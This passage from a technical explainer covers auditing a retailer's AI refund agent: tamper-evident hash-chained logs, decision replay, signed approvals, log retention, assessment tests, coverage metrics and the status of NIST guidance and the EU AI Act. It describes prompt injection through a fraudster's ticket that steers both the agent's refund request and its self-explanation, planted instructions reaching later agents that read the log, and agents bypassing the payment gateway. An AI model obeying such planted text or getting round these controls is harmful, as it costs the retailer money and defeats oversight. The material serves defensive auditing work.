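Suppose Tom's entry originally had Priya's name in it, and someone changed it. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the chain looks like this:

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests a $240 refund | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Priya Nair approves it | 7c09 | d52e |
| 3 | Payment system pays $240 | 1be4 | 90aa |

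The reviewer recomputes the hashes and finds the first mismatch at entry 2. Entry 1 is therefore intact, and entry 2 or its stored hash has changed. Entry 3 doesn't match either, although its text is unchanged, because its hash depends on entry 2. The reviewer can't tell from the chain whose name was there before or who changed it.

A careful editor would also replace the stored hashes with d52e and 90aa, and the altered chain would then pass the check. As Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge, a chain alone can't stop someone who controls all of the log's storage from rewriting its history. The retailer needs to keep a copy of the latest hash where the log's administrators can't change it. If that copy is 1be4 and the log now ends in 90aa, someone has rewritten the log.

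An administrator could still rewrite entries made since the last copy without being noticed. At 8,000 tool calls a day, with one log entry each, an hourly copy leaves up to about 330 entries exposed. An HMAC or a signature on each entry reduces this risk, because anyone rewriting an entry would also need the key.

Even a perfect chain can't prove that every event was recorded. If an agent used a forgotten payment key to bypass the gateway, its refund would be missing from the log, and the chain would still verify. It would also verify if the software had written a false entry. Finding missing events requires an independent source. The retailer could compare the log with the payment provider's statement each day. If the statement lists 500 refunds by the agent and the log lists 498, someone has to investigate the other two.

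### Replaying the decision

The reviewer may also want to check whether the gateway followed the retailer's rules. An exact rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so the reviewer can rerun the November decision. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues save the request, the evidence, the time and a hash of the policy for this purpose.

Leaving out any of these can change the answer. The retailer's rule is to pay refunds of up to $100 automatically, send larger ones to a clerk and refuse any above the price paid. Suppose version 8 of the rule, introduced in December, raised the automatic limit to $300. A full refund for the $240 coffee machine would have gone to a clerk under the old limit but would be automatic under version 8.

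| Inputs used in January | Total with this refund | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7, with the $0 refunded at the time | $240 | Ask a clerk |
| Version 7, with the $240 that the order shows now | $480 | Refuse |
| Version 8, with the $0 refunded at the time | $240 | Pay |

Only the top row reproduces the November decision. The retailer has to save the inputs that the rule used, because the payment system's current total already includes the disputed refund. If replaying the saved inputs gives a different result from the log, the log, the inputs or the engine has changed.

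When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed the feature that ties each decision to its policy version, their engine wrongly allowed 6.7% of cases in synthetic tests, up from none. Like their other synthetic results, this mainly shows that their design depends on the feature. Recording the decisions adds little delay. In a separate test of 110 requests, checking the rules and evidence and writing the log entry took an average of 10.4 milliseconds in total.

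Their engine can also report what would have changed a decision, by altering an input and applying the same rules again. For example, a $100 refund for the coffee machine would not have needed a clerk. Before changing a rule, the retailer can use the same method to run last month's requests through the new version and read the ones that get a different result.

A language model acting as a judge may give a different answer next time, so its decisions aren't repeatable in the same way. The retailer can only save the model's full input and its answer.

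### Re-running the agent

Running the agent again does not establish what it did in November, because it may take a different path. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the seed, a number that controls a model's random choices, but describe it only as making the same result "more likely". The provider may also have withdrawn the model by January.

Repeated runs can still show what the agent tends to do. The reviewer gives the agent the saved ticket and account data, with simulated tools so that it can't pay Daniel again. Suppose it requests the refund at once in 14 of 20 runs and asks for a photograph first in the other six. The November refund would then be fairly typical behaviour, but only the original trace shows what the agent did in November.

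### Why the model's explanation isn't a record of cause

An agent's explanation of why it requested the refund may not give the real reason. The explanation might be that the customer reported a leak and the machine was under guarantee. That could be true, but the model would be generating new text from the conversation, without a log of the computation that produced the request. It can therefore produce a plausible reason that had little to do with the request. If the ticket contained planted instructions, they could influence the explanation as well as the request.

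Reasoning the model wrote before the request is somewhat better evidence, because it was part of the input when the model produced the request. But it can still leave out whatever influenced the model most. The retailer should save both kinds of text as leads and label them as the model's output.

An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Suppose the reviewer finds an odd sentence in Daniel's ticket, deletes it and runs the agent another 20 times. If immediate refund requests fall from 14 to two, the sentence probably affects what the agent does.

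It is much easier to establish why the gateway allowed the refund, because that decision depended on a rule and an approval. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues record the matching rules and the evidence at the time of each decision, so nobody has to ask a model to reconstruct them later.

### Whether Tom can deny the approval

Non-repudiation means having enough evidence of an action that the party who took it can't plausibly deny it. The strength of that evidence depends on who else could have produced it.

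| Evidence that Tom approved | What Tom could still argue |
|---|---|
| A log entry with his name | Anyone who can write to the log could have made it |
| An entry linked to his signed-in session | Someone used his unlocked computer |
| An HMAC of the approval | The retailer holds the same secret key and could have made it |
| A digital signature from a security key that only he holds | Someone took the device, or the screen showed him a different request |

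An HMAC can protect the log from outsiders, but it can't settle a dispute between Tom and his employer because the same secret key creates and verifies it. With a digital signature, the retailer can verify Tom's approval using his public key but can't produce the signature itself. The signature should cover the order, amount, card and time, or someone could attach it to another refund. Even then, it would show that Tom approved the request but not whether he read it.

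Signing every approval takes extra effort, so the retailer might require signatures only for refunds above, say, $200. For smaller refunds, a session record and a protected log are probably enough.

Evidence about the agent has a similar limit, since a hijacked agent uses the same credentials. An ordinary record can prove little about a person's intention. Graeber's sign-in log showed that he had passed a second login check, but he had done so earlier, and nothing in the entry linked the check to the email.

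In a February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues, NIST was still asking how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorization. Existing methods can protect a record of actions and of a person's approval. Logging an agent's intent is much harder because the record usually relies on the model's own account.

### Keeping the log from becoming a leak

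To show what the agent had read, the retailer has to keep customers' messages and account data. At 8,000 tool responses a day, a year's log would hold 2.9 million responses in one place, and a thief might find it easier to copy the log than to hijack the agent.

OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and outputs by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace, as the sample record does with c-118. The content and the trace can then have different access rules and retention periods. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet defined a common way to write those references, so the retailer would need its own.

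This arrangement also lets the retailer delete text without breaking a hash chain. Deleting Daniel's ticket would break a chain that covers the ticket's full text, but the chain will still verify if each entry contains a hash of the text instead. Short or predictable text, such as a phone number, needs an HMAC rather than a plain hash, as it does in exact matching.

The retention period should depend on how late disputes arrive. Subject to any legal minimum, the retailer might keep the entries for two years and the text for 90 days, and hold the text for longer when someone opens a dispute. Ninety days of text is 720,000 tool responses. If someone first complained in the fifth month, the retailer would no longer have the text showing what the agent had read.

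Developers fixing a slow tool need timings and error codes, not Daniel's address, so they should see only the traces. An investigator could open the text for one ticket at a time, with a stated reason, and the system should log that access too. The people who run the agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete its records.

Sending data to outside monitoring services requires the same care. Wang describes a setting in his company's gateway that removes requests and responses before export, but it covers only certain fields. An email address that a developer puts in a custom field would still reach the monitoring service.

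An attack saved in the log can also affect agents that read it later. If the fraudster's ticket is in the log and the retailer asks another agent to summarise suspicious cases, that agent will read the planted instructions. It should therefore have no tools that can issue refunds, send messages or change the log.

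## Checking a deployment against standards, law and common practice

The retailer can now claim to have a registry, agent identities, a gateway, refund rules and an audit trail. An assessor has to find out whether they work. The assessor could be an internal auditor or an outside firm, but not someone who built the system.

### Matching each claim with evidence and a test

The assessor needs a test for each claim as well as documents. A written policy shows what the retailer intended, and a copy of a gateway rule shows that someone wrote the rule, but neither shows that the gateway would refuse a forbidden refund.

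| Claim | Evidence to request | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved agents can reach customer data | The registry and the access rule that depends on it | Run an unregistered copy of the agent on a test account | The system refuses and alerts a named person |
| The gateway enforces the refund rules | The current rules, and whether any are in trial mode | Request $101 on the ticket's order, then $45 on a different order | The gateway refuses both but allows $45 on the right order |
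| Agents can't bypass the gateway | Firewall rules and a list of payment credentials | Contact the payment system directly from the agent's server | The connection fails |
| The retailer can cut an agent off quickly | The procedure and its target time | Disable a test agent while it sends a harmless request every second | Requests fail within the target time |
| Staff can trace any refund to a person | Retention settings and a sample record | Reconstruct past refunds from the logs | The records show who asked, which rule applied and who approved |
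| A person oversees risky actions | The reviewer's name, authority and escalation route | Insert a harmless request that a clerk should refuse | The clerk refuses it |

Companies often have weak evidence for the last two claims. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." It adds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

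### Running the tests

To test whether unregistered agents are blocked, the assessor should try two copies of an agent, one with no identity and one with a valid identity but no registry entry. The second is like the forgotten holiday refund agent, and it will get through if the registry only lists agents and isn't used to block unlisted ones.

To test a forbidden call, the assessor should send the $900 refund request straight to the gateway with the test agent's token. If the assessor types "refund $900" into the chat instead and the model declines, the gateway never receives a request and its rules aren't tested. The assessor should also send the permitted $45 refund, because a gateway that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

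The **direct connection** test needs a working payment credential. With an expired one, the payment system would refuse the refund even if the network path were open.

After an agent's identity is revoked, the assessor records the time of its last successful request. The assessor repeats this test for each service and kind of access, since one block may not cover them all.

**Reconstruction.** The assessor should draw a random sample of refunds from the payment provider's statement, because a sample from the retailer's log can't include refunds missing from that log. Someone who doesn't run the system should then reconstruct them. If that person succeeds with all 30 refunds in a sample, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Succeeding with all 300 in a larger sample would lower that limit to about 1%.

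These tests should run on the live system with test accounts, because a separate test environment may have different rules. The retailer can automate the first four and repeat them every night. It should record which versions of the agent and rules produced each result, because an agent that changes twice a month will soon differ from the version that passed.

### Measuring coverage

The tests show whether a control works for the agents the assessor tried. Coverage is the share of the company's agents that have the control. For example, the retailer might know of 150 agents but estimate, from the overlap between its lists, that 180 exist.

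| Control | Agents | Share of 150 known agents | Share of 180 estimated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 120 | 80% | 67% |
| Own identity | 105 | 70% | 58% |
| Uses the gateway | 75 | 50% | 42% |

The last column assumes that none of the 30 unfound agents has any of these controls, which is reasonable because a registry entry or gateway traffic would probably have revealed them. The estimate of 180 agents may be too low, and if there are 240, gateway coverage is 31%.

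The three percentages don't show how many agents have all three controls. The number could be as high as 75, if every agent behind the gateway is also registered and has its own identity. It could also be zero, because 30 agents lack registration, 45 lack an identity and 75 lack the gateway, so each of the 150 agents could be missing one control. The retailer should also count the agents that have all three.

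It also has to define "uses the gateway". An agent that sends its account lookups through the gateway but contacts the payment system directly shouldn't count as covered.

### Weighting coverage by what agents can do

A 50% figure treats an agent that issues refunds the same as one that answers questions about opening hours. The retailer can instead give each agent a weight based on the harm it could do:

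| What the agent can do | Agents | Weight each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move money | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Read private data, but not move money | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Use public information only | 100 | 1 | 100 |

With 75 agents behind the gateway, unweighted coverage is 50% whichever agents the team connected, but weighted coverage depends on the choice. If the team connected the easiest agents first, all 75 might use only public information, and weighted coverage would be 75 / 1,500 = 5%. If it started with the 50 agents in the top two rows and added 25 from the bottom row, weighted coverage would be 1,425 / 1,500 = 95%.

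The weights are a matter of judgement. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, the two results would be 23% and 77%. The retailer should therefore also report plain counts for each row, such as "10 of 10 agents that can move money".

Undiscovered agents make the weighted figure much less certain. The better team's 95% falls to 93% if all 30 undiscovered agents use only public information, but to 32% if they can all move money. Finding out what these agents can do may therefore matter more than connecting another 20 harmless ones.

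### Where NIST's work on agent identity stands

NIST's project on agent identity is still at the planning stage, so it does not yet give assessors an official standard to test against. Booth and colleagues published the concept paper on February 5, 2026, and took comments until April 2. Co-author Ryan Galluzzo reported more than 600 formal responses in the notice for a November 10 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The notice still called the demonstration project "planned".

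NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback with no fixed deadline. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper uses "AI".)

A NIST post that draws on the comments covers familiar problems, such as shared credentials and consent fatigue. It also warns about elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting more information from a user. If Tom enters his password in response to such a request, the agent can impersonate him. The assessor could test for this with a harmless tool that asks for a password.

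NIST plans to produce a practice guide, with example systems that it builds in its laboratories from commercial products. Booth and colleagues propose three possible uses: helping staff with everyday work, security, and software development. The first phase excludes outside agents from untrusted sources and leaves public-facing agents for possible later work. This phase may therefore help the retailer more with its internal agents than with the one that answers Maria.

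A separate NIST request for information covered agent security more broadly. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that many responses called for unique agent identities, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. The respondents agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Some respondents would profit from their own proposals. Okta, which sells identity software, wants "first-class digital identities" for agents, and GoDaddy, which sells web domains, wants agent names tied to domains.

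### Which guidance is binding

NIST's control overlays are a more direct source for a checklist. They adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, covers management as well as technology. Under it, companies should limit an agent's risks before launch, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

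The security non-profit OWASP publishes a list of ten risks for agents, which is useful for finding gaps in the tests. One risk is that an attacker corrupts an agent's memory to affect its later work. The retailer's agent starts a new session for each ticket, so the assessor should plant a harmless instruction in one ticket and confirm that it doesn't affect the next. Another risk is a failure that spreads from one agent to others, which none of the six tests above covers.

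| Document | Is it binding on the retailer? |
|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper | No; it asks for comments |
| NIST's control overlays | No, though US federal agencies must follow NIST's underlying control catalogue |
| Singapore's framework | No; it is voluntary |
| OWASP's list | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the retailer uses AI in the EU, but many duties cover only certain systems |
| European Commission's guidelines on the Act | No; only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation |

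A contract can make voluntary guidance binding. If the retailer agrees in a contract with a payment provider to follow NIST's overlays, it has to follow them even though no law requires their use. Existing privacy and consumer laws also apply whether or not they mention agents.

### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. It distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it, from its deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use can be both, and would then have both sets of duties.

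European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties for these systems:

- **Logging:** keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as the deployer controls them, for a suitable period of at least six months.
- **Oversight:** assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- **Monitoring:** follow the provider's instructions, and suspend the system and tell the provider and authorities if it may present a risk as the Act defines it. The deployer must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.
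- **Notice:** tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them.

The retailer planned to keep log entries for two years and the text its agent read for 90 days. For a high-risk agent, 90 days would be too short for any of that text that is part of the automatic logs, unless another law, such as data protection law, requires earlier deletion. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, so a company that buys an agent should check what the vendor keeps and for how long.

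These duties do not apply yet. Papers from early 2026 often give August 2, 2026, as the start date, which was correct at the time. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, moved it:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
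| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

*EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists eight main changes. None of them removes the deployer's duties on logging, oversight or monitoring.

The amendment also changed the rule for older systems. A high-risk system already in use before the new start date has to comply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. An agent might soon lose this exemption, because its developers may add tools or replace its model every few months. The registry's saved versions would help a company show what had changed, but the company would still have to judge whether the change was significant.

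### When an internal agent falls outside these duties

The retailer's customer-service agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, although the retailer's own registry classes it as "high" risk. Classification under the Act depends on the system's intended purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system whose purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III can't be high-risk under that part of the Act. Issuing refunds isn't one of those uses, however much money a hijacked agent could lose.

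An agent used only inside the company can still be high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas in Annex III, so an internal agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk. The customer-service agent could also become high-risk if the retailer had it assess Maria's creditworthiness before letting her buy another kettle in instalments.

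The law firm Arthur Cox explains that putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't change a system's classification, because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems. A company also can't avoid the duties by dividing the work between agents. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, connected agents are assessed as a whole, with a limited exception for separable parts that do only procedural or preparatory work.

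General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a whole system may count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. Recording a narrow purpose for an agent in the registry therefore helps legally as well as with security, as long as the agent's instructions and permissions match that purpose.

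A buyer can also take on the provider's duties. If the retailer bought an assistant that wasn't high-risk and changed its intended purpose to ranking job applicants, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The retailer should check for this whenever a team changes an agent's purpose.

Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk. The provider must document its assessment of this before the system goes into use and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

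Other parts of the Act cover agents that aren't high-risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the transparency duties have generally applied since August 2, 2026. Under these duties, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, so the live chat should make this clear to Maria. Providers must also mark AI-generated content, and those with systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply. The duty to train staff is now lighter, as companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

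### What surveys show about actual practice

In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, announced that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish AI agents' activity from people's. The original report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), shows that 32% could do so "very clearly". The 68% is everyone else, which would include people who could usually tell the difference. In the same survey, 69% at least somewhat agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it.

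The survey received 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Baron's more specific findings are more useful to an assessor. Asked how their agents identify themselves, with multiple answers allowed, 43% of respondents reported shared service accounts, 36% dedicated agent identities and 31% a human user's identity. A third didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed. The retailer can't compare its 70% identity coverage with the 36%, because the 70% is a share of its agents and the 36% is the share of respondents whose organisations use any dedicated agent identities.

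The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) also claims that 85% of organisations use agents in production. This figure seems to come from subtracting the 15% who said their agents weren't in production from 100%. But another 18% of respondents said they used no agents at all, so the true share can't be above 82%.

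A second survey, also from January, had 418 responses. Its press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), again has a headline that overstates the results. The 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, which makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that they have unknown agents now. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write its questions too. Only 11% of respondents said their systems automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds the agent's permitted scope, while 38% require a person's approval.

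In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises are in time to trust phase* (2026), 84% of respondents doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned that survey. A November survey for BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, found that 56% of security leaders had agents acting for employees outside their existing controls. It also found that 98% had a policy on using AI, but only 56% backed it with comprehensive technical controls. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026), a news article about the BlackFog survey, gives no sample size.

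Each of the four sponsors sells a remedy for the problem its survey found. That affects which questions they ask and which results they headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. The surveys also record what people believe about their systems, and those beliefs can be wrong. In Token Security's survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, although 82% had recently found one they didn't know about.

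The same survey found that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. An assessor can check for this at the retailer in an afternoon by asking for a list of agents retired in the past year and trying each one's old credentials. If the retailer has no list, the assessor can start by trying the holiday refund agent's credentials.
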